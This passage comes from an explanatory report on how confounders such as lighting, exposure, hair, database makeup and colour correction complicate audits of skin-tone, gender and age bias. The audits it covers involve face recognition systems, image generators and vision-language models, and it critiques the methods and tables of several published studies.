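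| Source of lightness | Models that included lightness (%) | Models that included race (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colormeter | 97.2 | 16.5 |
| Photographs | 29.2 | 99.6 |

The 16.5% is not a concern, because this procedure includes an irrelevant factor about 16% of the time. With the photographs, however, the procedure nearly always included race, which had no effect, and usually left out lightness, which did have an effect. The average estimated effect of lightness fell from 0.01 to 0.003.

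Noise in the lightness measurements weakens their link to the scores, much as wrong labels shrink a measured gap between groups. Race is closely related to the volunteers' true lightness and doesn't change with the camera, so the procedure attributes to race the part of lightness's effect that the noise hides.

The simulation doesn't show that real systems respond to lightness rather than race. The same mistake can happen in reverse. If face shape causes the errors, an auditor who measures skin tone precisely but records only a few broad racial groups may attribute them to skin tone. Howard and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance which of several related factors to use, or to interpret the chosen model cautiously.

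### Evidence that skin tone doesn't explain false matches

At a fixed threshold, face recognition generally produces more false matches for African Americans than for White Americans. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes two experiments in which Krishnapriya and colleagues tested whether darker skin was the reason.

The researchers used only police-style portraits of African American men, which kept race and gender constant. Two face recognition programs scored the similarity of pairs of portraits showing different men. The researchers sampled pairs from just above the score that only one pair in 10,000 exceeds, where false matches are likely, and from the middle of the score range, where they are unlikely. Three observers rated the skin tone in each picture from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

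For both programs, the skin-tone ratings differed only slightly between the two samples. If darker skin caused false matches, dark ratings should have been clearly more common among the high-scoring pairs.

In the second experiment, the researchers used the grey background to correct each picture's colours, which changed individual ratings a lot. For one man with 150 pictures, an ITA-based program's ratings were mostly types I to III before the correction and III to V afterwards. But the high-scoring and middle pairs still had similar skin tones, whether the program or six human observers rated them.

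The experiments are good evidence against a strong effect of skin tone among African American men. They are weaker evidence about the difference between very light and very dark skin, because the first experiment had almost no pictures rated I or II. They also don't contradict the Maryland results, which concern missed matches and undetected faces.

Brightness may still affect false matches. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found more false matches when both faces in a pair were very dark or very bright than when both had medium brightness. The best brightness range was 160 to 205 on a scale from 0 to 255. About 62% of the pictures of White men fell within this range, but only 24% of the pictures of African American men did. For women, the figures were 59% for White women and 28% for African American women.

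If skin tone were the main reason for those very dark pictures, Krishnapriya and colleagues would probably have found more dark skin among their high-scoring pairs. Exposure, which can vary a lot between pictures of the same man, may matter more than his skin tone.

International comparisons also suggest that something other than skin tone drives false matches. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST researcher, gives results for one program and men aged 20 to 35:

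| Both men born in | Rate of false matches |
|---|---|
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |

Vietnamese men usually have much lighter skin than Ghanaian men, but their false match rates are almost the same. Indian men usually have darker skin than Vietnamese men, but their false match rate is less than half as high. A shortage of training images from some regions, one of the explanations NIST mentions, would fit this pattern better than skin tone does.

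### Comparing people with the same type of hair

Hair is another possible confounder, especially for software that has to draw a box around a whole person. Gustafson and colleagues therefore compared lighter people (MST 1 to 3) with darker people (MST 8 to 10) within each hair type in FACET. The detector was again Faster R-CNN. In this table, a positive number means that it did better on lighter people:

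| Hair type | Gap in average recall (points) | Gap on strict test (points) | Gap on loose test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 6.6 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| Coily | 3.3 | 6.4 | −0.3 |
| Dreadlocks | 2.4 | 9.1 | −0.2 |
| Wavy | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Curly | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Straight | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

The gap in average recall between light and dark skin almost disappears for wavy and curly hair and reverses slightly for straight hair. This suggests that dark skin does not always make it harder to draw an accurate box.

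But differences in hair type can't explain the whole gap either, because it is largest among bald people. Light-skinned and dark-skinned bald people may still differ in other ways, such as age, clothing or what they are doing in the picture. The figures for dreadlocks are probably uncertain, since few light-skinned people have them.

In the loose test, the detector found darker people slightly more often than lighter people for every hair type except bald. The extra complete misses at the dark end of the scale must therefore come largely from bald people and from people whose hair type annotators couldn't determine. Many in the second group were probably wearing hats, facing away or far from the camera. An auditor who hadn't recorded hair or visibility could easily attribute those misses to skin tone.

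### Trying to change only the skin

An auditor can avoid some confounders by editing photographs to show the same face with lighter and darker skin. The features, hair and pose should stay the same, but editing tools can also change other details, as happened in Thong and colleagues' work.

Even a perfect edit that only recolours the skin doesn't fully reproduce what a real camera would have recorded. The camera might have used a different exposure for someone with darker skin, and a dim picture contains more random noise. Testing with such edits could therefore miss the kind of problem that the Maryland tests found. Recolouring can also produce combinations of skin and features that are rare in training data. A program that fails on an Icelandic politician's face edited to have very dark skin may work well on most Ghanaians.

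Image generators can draw synthetic faces in many shades, so auditors don't need to photograph anyone. But a generator learns from pictures in which skin tone, features and hair go together, so when an auditor asks for darker skin, the generator may also widen the nose or change the hair. People can check the pictures for these changes, but a recognition program may respond to changes that people don't notice.

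An auditor can avoid using artificial faces by pairing each dark-skinned person with a real light-skinned person of the same gender, similar age and same hair type, photographed with the same camera. The pairs can still differ in face shape and in anything else the auditor didn't record. Strict matching also discards people without a counterpart, such as many dark-skinned people with dreadlocks, so the result may not apply to them. Comparing people within one racial group, as Krishnapriya and colleagues did, keeps features more similar but narrows the range of skin tones.

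Controlled lighting removes differences between rooms, but an auditor still has to decide whether to hold the lighting or the brightness of the faces constant. Under the same lamp and camera settings, darker skin reflects less light to the camera and so appears darker in the image. The auditor could instead adjust the lamp until lighter and darker faces are equally bright in the image. If a performance gap appears under equal light and disappears at equal brightness, exposure is the likely cause, and better lighting could fix it. If the gap remains, the auditor should examine facial features, hair or training data, which controlled lighting does not equalise.

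Photographing the same person at several light levels is the cleanest way to test the effect of exposure, because the face stays the same. But the person's skin tone also stays the same, so this test can't show whether skin tone matters apart from exposure.

### Confounders in gender and age comparisons

Comparisons between women and men also have many confounders. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports a consensus that face recognition is less accurate for women, who often have higher rates of both false matches and false non-matches. Women are more likely to wear make-up and have long hair, and their faces are smaller on average. In one set of measurements of young White adults in North America, the distance from the bridge of the nose to the chin averaged 111.8 mm for women and 121.3 mm for men.

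In Sirotin's 2021 presentation, men's pictures matched each other better than women's when the two pictures were taken on different days, but not when they were taken on the same day. Make-up and hairstyles can change from one day to the next while face size stays the same, so they seem a more likely cause of the gap than face size.

Camera placement can create gender gaps too. NIST notes that a camera at the wrong height photographs very tall or very short people at an angle, which increases missed matches. Women are shorter on average, so this could affect them differently from men.

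The makeup of a database affects who is likely to be falsely matched. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) point out that if a most-wanted list contains mostly men, an innocent man is more likely than an innocent woman to match someone on it.

Age comparisons have similar problems. For example, older people wear glasses more often, and glasses also increased failures at the kiosk. Reviewers had recorded who was wearing glasses, so the kiosk study could separate the effects of age and glasses, and it still found more failures among older people.

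Confounders can be as strong for gender and age as for skin tone. But dim light can both cause an error and put a light-skinned person in the dark-skinned group, while it seldom changes a gender or age label.

The usual way to control for lighting is to compare groups using only bright pictures. This works better for gender than for skin tone, because choosing bright pictures also removes many people with dark skin, and those who remain may have been photographed in unusually strong light.

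### How official tests group people

Official tests of face recognition mostly group people by ancestry in some form. The most recent ones include:

| Test | Groups |
|---|---|
| NIST, comparing two pictures (March 2025) | region of birth, sex, age |
| NIST, searching a database (December 2025) | region of birth, sex |
| UK National Physical Laboratory (October 2025) | self-defined ethnicity, gender, age |
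| US Department of Homeland Security (2023–2024) | race, skin tone, gender, age |

NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity because it has no detailed ethnicity data. It selects countries with little recent immigration from other continents and groups them into regions. Comparing these regions can show whether a program mixes up people from one region more often than people from another, which is useful to a border agency. But the comparison can't separate the effects of skin tone, facial features and training data.

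The makeup of the database also confounds comparisons between groups. In one example from NIST, searches for women who weren't in the database gave false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. But the database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and only 10,675 West African women, so an East Asian woman had far more chances to match someone similar. If nearly all false matches were with women from the same region, adjusting for these numbers would change the ratios to roughly 60 and 50.

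*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) evaluated the program that searches Britain's Police National Database, using 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody pictures. It grouped results by ethnicity, which is the right choice for checking whether the police treat ethnic groups equally. At one threshold, searches for people who weren't in the database gave a false match for 0.04% of pictures of White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

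The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Skin tone alone is very unlikely to explain that difference, since Black women and men have broadly similar skin tones. The program may give higher scores to Black women's pictures in general. At a slightly stricter threshold, it correctly found 98.0% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, and falsely matched 1.2% of the women and none of the men.

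Age had a large effect too, with false matches for 5.2% of people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% of those aged 42 to 76. Fewer than a quarter of the custody pictures showed people over 40, so older volunteers had fewer people of their own age to be mistaken for. That probably explains some of the difference, but not all.

Of these bodies, only the US Department of Homeland Security reports results by skin tone as well as race. According to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), the department tested airport identity checks on more than 1,600 volunteers. Face detection and face matching each worked more than 99% of the time, with no significant differences by age, gender, race or skin tone. The face detector in a prototype for another airport service worked only 88% to 97% of the time, depending partly on skin tone and race, according to Biometric Update's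 *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*.

Separate figures for race and skin tone don't show which one matters, because many people are in both the Black group and the dark-skinned group. An auditor would need to compare results across skin tones within each racial group. The National Physical Laboratory's test could have included this comparison with little extra work, since its volunteers were photographed in person and a colormeter reading takes only moments.

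## Auditing image generators and models that describe people

An image generator depicts people who don't exist, so an auditor can judge only their apparent colour and perceived tone. The auditor can't measure their skin reflectance, ask them to report their own tone, or get a second photograph in better light.

The generator also determines the lighting. Suppose it draws doctors in bright clinics and homeless people on dark streets, with faces that viewers would match to the same shade. An auditor who measures skin pixels will record darker skin for the homeless people. Correcting for the lighting will eliminate that difference in tone, but it will also remove a real difference in how the generator portrays the two groups. Either result is useful if the auditor states whether it was corrected for lighting.

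Correcting for lighting is also harder in generated images than in photographs, because their lighting doesn't have to obey physics. A face can have a warm glow while the wall behind it stays neutral. Howard and colleagues could check their corrections against colormeter readings, but an auditor of generated faces can only check whether viewers agree with the result.

### Two generators asked for "a person"

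*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested what two commercial generators draw when the user doesn't specify gender, race or age. The generators were Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they stood in January 2026. Each generator received each of four prompts 400 times, which produced 3,200 images in total.

A face-analysis program classified each person as a man or a woman, but measuring skin tone took more steps. Balestri's software first evened out the contrast, then treated the brightest background pixels as white and shifted the whole picture's colours to match. It masked the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, sorted the remaining skin pixels into four clusters of similar colour, and averaged the largest clusters. It then picked the closest shade on the Monk scale and two other scales.

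| Prompt (plus "photorealistic") | Women, GPT (%) | Women, Gemini (%) | Average Monk shade, GPT | Average Monk shade, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8 | 86.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| "a person" | 36.2 | 99.0 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| "an individual" | 8.0 | 89.8 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| "someone" | 72.5 | 99.5 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

Overall, 94% of the people Gemini generated were women, and 71% of those GPT generated were men. The face-analysis program labelled about 96% of Gemini's people and 97% of GPT's as White. An audit of race alone would therefore have found the two generators almost identical and missed the difference in skin tone, which was 1.6 Monk shades for the prompt "a person".

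Balestri also reports that women had darker skin than men, and suggests that blush and warm-toned make-up may be part of the reason. But 76% of the women came from Gemini and 92% of the men from GPT, so this is mostly a comparison of the two generators. GPT's results also don't fit the make-up explanation well. Its share of women rose from 1% for "a human being" to 73% for "someone", yet the average shade became very slightly lighter.

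The gender result is easier to interpret than the skin-tone result. The face-analysis program has only two gender categories and surely misclassified some faces, but it would have to be wrong about nearly half of the people in Gemini's pictures for the true split to be even. For skin tone, each step of the colour correction can change the measured tone. Balestri says that skin tones measure darker in uncorrected pictures but gives no figures for them, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the generators depends on the correction.

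### Whether the results can be pooled

Other audits try to control the lighting through the prompt. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) used three versions of the open generator Stable Diffusion to generate images of people with one of 93 stigmatised identities, such as having psoriasis or being homeless, and of a person with no such identity. Every prompt ended with "neutral background, daylight", and they generated 50 images per prompt with each version.

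Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, asked three generators for a standard ID photo with a clean background. They used 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, and collected 100 images per prompt from each generator. Lu instead had people judge the generated pictures and allow for the lighting themselves.

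| Audit | Generators | How it handles lighting | Measure of skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balestri | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, GPT Image 1.5 | corrects colours afterwards | nearest shade on three scales |
| Wilson and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL | asks for daylight | lightness and hue of skin pixels |
| Mucher and colleagues | Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, Flux Schnell | asks for an ID photo | lightness and hue of skin pixels |
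| Lu | Stable Diffusion XL and 3 Large Turbo, FLUX.1-dev | annotators allow for it | six named categories |

A generator can fail to follow a request for daylight, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that it may light some identities differently from others. Asking for an ID photo also makes the test less realistic, because someone who wants a picture of a lawyer for a presentation probably won't ask for a passport photo.

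The published results can't be pooled. Mucher and colleagues based their colour measurements on Wilson and colleagues' method, so their audits are the most comparable. But Wilson and colleagues averaged the largest clusters of similar pixels, while Mucher and colleagues averaged all the skin pixels, including any in shadow or glare. The prompts are a bigger obstacle, because an average over people with various surnames can't be combined with an average over people with various diseases.

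An auditor could instead pool the images, measure them all with one method, and compare only prompts that the audits share, such as a plain request for a person. Balestri has published all 3,200 images, so at least one audit's images are available for this.

Even results for the same generator can seem to conflict. When Wilson and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for Black or African American people, the people in the images had an average skin lightness (L\*) of only 32.7. Lu found that the same generator often drew brown skin when the prompt asked for dark skin. The two studies used different prompts, and Lu's annotators may have judged a person in a dim picture to have lighter skin than the pixels suggest.

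### Asking for a particular tone

Lu's test has a clear standard, because each prompt requested a skin tone. For each of six tones, from dark to pale, Lu collected 200 images per generator, half of women and half of men. The prompts also varied the hairstyle, clothes, background and lighting. The annotators agreed that the person had the requested tone in 61% of Stable Diffusion XL's images, 58% of Stable Diffusion 3's and 56% of FLUX's.

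The rest of the prompt affected the skin tone. When asked for pale skin, FLUX drew it in only 49 of 200 images. It succeeded in 33 of the 40 images whose prompts also mentioned snow or night-time, but in only 16 of the other 160 (10%). Braided hair tended to make the skin darker even when the prompt asked for pale skin. An auditor who requested pale people only in snowy scenes would have thought that FLUX followed the instruction well.

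Some of the failures may come from disagreement about what the words mean. "Tan" and "medium" have no fixed colours, and if a generator always draws "light" skin one category darker than the annotators expect, all of those images count as wrong. Lu also trained Stable Diffusion XL further on the TrueSkin pictures, which raised its score from 61% to 65%. With 1,200 images per test, a gain that small could be partly chance.

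*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) tested 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Its main prompts specified a sex, an occupation and one of 14 groups, such as "Black", "Brazilian" or "Ethiopian". These prompts give a clear standard for judging the sex of the person in the image but not their skin tone, because a Brazilian doctor, for example, could have almost any tone.

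### What counts as a fair share

When the prompt doesn't specify a skin tone, an auditor needs an expected distribution to compare the pictures with. This is fairly easy for gender because about half of all people are women, so a generator that draws women 94% of the time is clearly skewed. Many countries also publish the sex and age of people in each occupation, but they rarely measure skin tone.

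Mucher and colleagues compared generated images with US census figures for race. They used occupations, places and surnames in their prompts because US courts and agencies already accept evidence based on these in discrimination cases. For each prompt, they added up the absolute differences between the generated and census shares of each racial group, then halved the total to get a distance. For example, if an occupation is 60% White, 20% Black and 20% Asian, and the people in the generated images are 90% White, 5% Black and 5% Asian, the distance is (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 2, or 0.30.

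The average distance from the US population was 0.31 for Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Stable Diffusion was the worst of the three by this measure, but its images also had the darkest and most varied skin tones. Many of them showed Asian people, which put it further from the US population but would put it closer to the world's. Imagen 4 Fast rarely generated dark-skinned people, and only 40 of its roughly 15,000 images had a skin lightness below 40.

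The comparison is imperfect even for race, because census categories are self-reported, whereas an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned the generated people to racial groups. Agreement (kappa) between the model and two human raters averaged 0.715, compared with 0.786 between the humans. Agreement on who looked Hispanic was much lower, at 0.463.

Even with accurate reference data, someone must decide what a generator should draw. Only about 5% of US lawyers are Black, and Mucher and colleagues ask whether a generator should match that figure or show a more equal profession. They leave the choice to the schools and other institutions that buy these systems. The same question arises for gender and age, but in those cases an auditor can at least say how far the pictures are from the real profession.

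Wilson and colleagues needed no census because they used each generator's pictures of people with no stigmatised identity as the reference. This comparison can show that a generator draws poor people with darker skin than other people, but not whether it draws everyone too light. They also compared the pictures with three collections of real faces. Thong and colleagues had found few people with dark, yellowish skin in two of these collections, so a generator that matched those two would copy the imbalance.

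### Brazil's census

Brazil's census comes closer than most to recording skin tone. It asks people for their *cor ou raça* ("colour or race") and offers five answers: *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown), *amarela* (yellow) and *indígena* (Indigenous). In 2022, about 45% of people chose *parda*, 44% *branca* and 10% *preta*. These figures seem to give an auditor the reference needed for the prompt "a person from Brazil".

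However, *amarela* refers to East Asian ancestry and *indígena* to Indigenous identity, whatever the person's skin tone. The other three are colour words, but people choose their own category, and family, region or politics can influence the choice. The share choosing *preta* rose from about 8% in 2010 to 10% in 2022, probably in part because people changed how they described themselves. Two people with equally light skin can truthfully give different answers, so no table can convert "45% *parda*" into Monk shades.

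An auditor could ask Brazilian annotators to sort the generated faces into the census categories, but this would compare observers' judgements with the census's self-descriptions. A better method would be to have the same annotators also label photographs of a random sample of Brazilians, and use those labels as the reference. Sociologists have done something similar in Latin America with PERLA, an eleven-colour palette that survey interviewers matched to people's faces. For sex and age, the auditor could use the census as the reference.

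### Average tone and variety

Two generators can have the same average skin tone but produce very different mixes of skin tones. For example, one might give everyone a skin lightness of 50, while the other draws half its people at 35 and half at 65. Wilson and colleagues therefore also measured how much each picture's skin colour differed from the average for its prompt. They used a colour-difference formula in which viewers may hardly notice differences below 5.

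| Stable Diffusion version | Average lightness, no stigma | Average lightness, stigmatised | Colour difference, no stigma | Colour difference, stigmatised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 2.1 | 58.1 | 59.5 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| XL | 58.3 | 57.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

Stable Diffusion XL generated people with darker skin on average than version 1.5 did, but with much less variation in skin tone. Auditors who reported only the average might have called this progress, since earlier versions generated mostly light-skinned people.

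Wilson and colleagues conclude that the newest version links dark skin more strongly with stigma. The averages support this only weakly, because skin darkened by 9.2 units for people with a stigmatised identity and by nearly as much, 8.6 units, for people without one. Some individual prompts are better evidence. For example, the average skin lightness of people described as "working class or poor" fell from 61 in version 1.5 to 38 in XL.

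Some methods remove variety. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) used Stable Diffusion XL to generate many portraits for each of 40 prompts, such as "a judge" or "a felon", and merged each set into one face by taking the median colour at each pixel. The merged portraits are quick to understand, and in an experiment with 291 people they communicated bias as well as a data table did. But the merged judge could look like a man even if 40% of the judges were women, and it could look light-skinned even if a minority of the judges had dark skin.

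Ding and colleagues report that prompt type, such as criminal or white-collar, explains 59% of the variation in skin tone among 40 merged faces. Individual pictures vary more, so prompt type probably explains a smaller share of the differences that users see.

The choice of scale can also change which generator's pictures seem more varied. For the prompt "a person", Gemini's pictures varied less than GPT's on the Monk scale (standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.5 shades), but the same pictures varied more than GPT's on the PERLA scale (1.0 and 0.8), because the two scales space their colours differently. Measuring variety in colour units, as Wilson and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

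Audits that use only portraits can also miss variety among people in the same picture. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 with prompts for both individuals and teams. For most types of team prompt, most of the groups had mixed skin tones. Gender was also more balanced in teams than in pictures of one person, although Imagen 4 still produced more men than women.

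### One test for gender, race, age and skin tone

Models that answer questions about pictures can be tested on photographs of real people, but the questions may have no correct answer. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) introduced GRAS, a test that asks a model whether the person in a photograph has a personality trait such as honesty or cruelty. Nobody can tell from a face whether someone is honest, so the model's answers shouldn't depend on the person's group.

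GRAS tests 50 positive and 50 negative traits, with each question worded in five ways, for example "Is the person in the image honest?" and "Does the person look honest?" It records the probability that the model answers "yes". A trait counts as biased for an attribute if a statistical test finds a difference between groups (p ≤ 0.05) with any of the five wordings. The final score is the average number of biased traits across gender, race, age and skin tone. Five small open models scored between 98 and 100 out of 100.

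An unbiased model would usually score above zero by chance, although Malik and colleagues treat zero as the unbiased score. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so five independent tests have a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of at least one. An unbiased model would therefore score about 23 if the five wordings gave independent results, or about 5 if they always gave the same result. The five models' scores are far above both figures.

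GRAS has ten skin-tone groups but only two gender groups, which leaves fewer photographs in each skin-tone group. The skin-tone test uses 1,440 photographs, or 144 per shade, while the gender test uses 3,570, or about 1,785 per gender. Having more groups doesn't give skin tone more false alarms, because a single test checks whether any of the ten averages differ.

With those numbers, the gender test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations. If answers change steadily from the lightest shade to the darkest, the skin-tone test needs a difference of about 0.33 standard deviations between those two shades for the same chance of detection. A model with the same modest gap for both attributes could therefore be found biased by gender but not by skin tone.

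There are other reasons the results for different attributes aren't comparable. The skin-tone photographs come from a separate collection with no race labels, so the test can't separate the effect of skin tone from that of race. Some combinations of age and gender are scarce among the three lightest shades. Nearly every trait counts as biased for every attribute, so the score can't show which attribute has the larger bias problem.

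Malik and colleagues' figures for each group are more informative. This table shows the percentage of negative traits for which a group's average probability of a "yes" was higher than the overall average:

| Group | PaliGemma 2 | LLaVA 1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Phi-4 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| MST 7 | 28 | 58 | 28 | 46 | 30 |
| MST 9 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
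| MST 10 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 10 |
| Women | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Men | 86 | 100 | 62 | 98 | 72 |
| Aged 20–29 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 26 |
| Aged 50–59 | 84 | 82 | 90 | 96 | 6 |

The figures from Malik and colleagues can't follow the rule they state, which is that a trait counts here if the group is above average with at least one wording. Under that rule, the percentages for men and women should add up to at least 100, because for any wording either men or women must be above the average for both. For Qwen2.5-VL they add up to 68. The figures make sense if a trait counts only when the group is above average with all five wordings, which would make the results for dark skin stronger evidence of bias.

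The table shows the direction of the differences but not their size. A group counts as above average whether its probability is higher by a tenth of a point or by 30 points. So LLaVA isn't necessarily as biased against men as against people with the darkest skin, even though both figures are 100%.

### Guessing gender, age and skin type

Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models on questions that do have recorded answers. The models estimated the gender, age and Fitzpatrick type of people in both Casual Conversations datasets, with 120 samples from each group. These were Gemini's results on the first dataset:

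| Attribute | Counts as correct | Gemini (%) | Giving everyone the same answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | exact match | 96.7 | 50 |
| Fitzpatrick type | within one type | 90.4 | 50 |
| Age | within five years | 54.2 | about 17 |

The margin of error allowed for skin type is far more generous than the one for age, which may be why Gemini seems much better at skin type. A model that always answers "type III" is counted as right for everyone with types II, III and IV, which is half of a balanced sample. Qwen 2.5 Omni did almost exactly this on the second dataset and scored 50%.

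The margin also hides errors that would matter in an audit. Gemini never answered "type I" on either dataset, yet it scored 78% and 63% on people with type I skin, because "type II" counted as correct. On the second dataset it scored 100% for type III, although it labelled 55% of those people type IV. An audit that used Gemini's labels and the *Gender Shades* groups would put more than half of the people with type III skin in the darker group.
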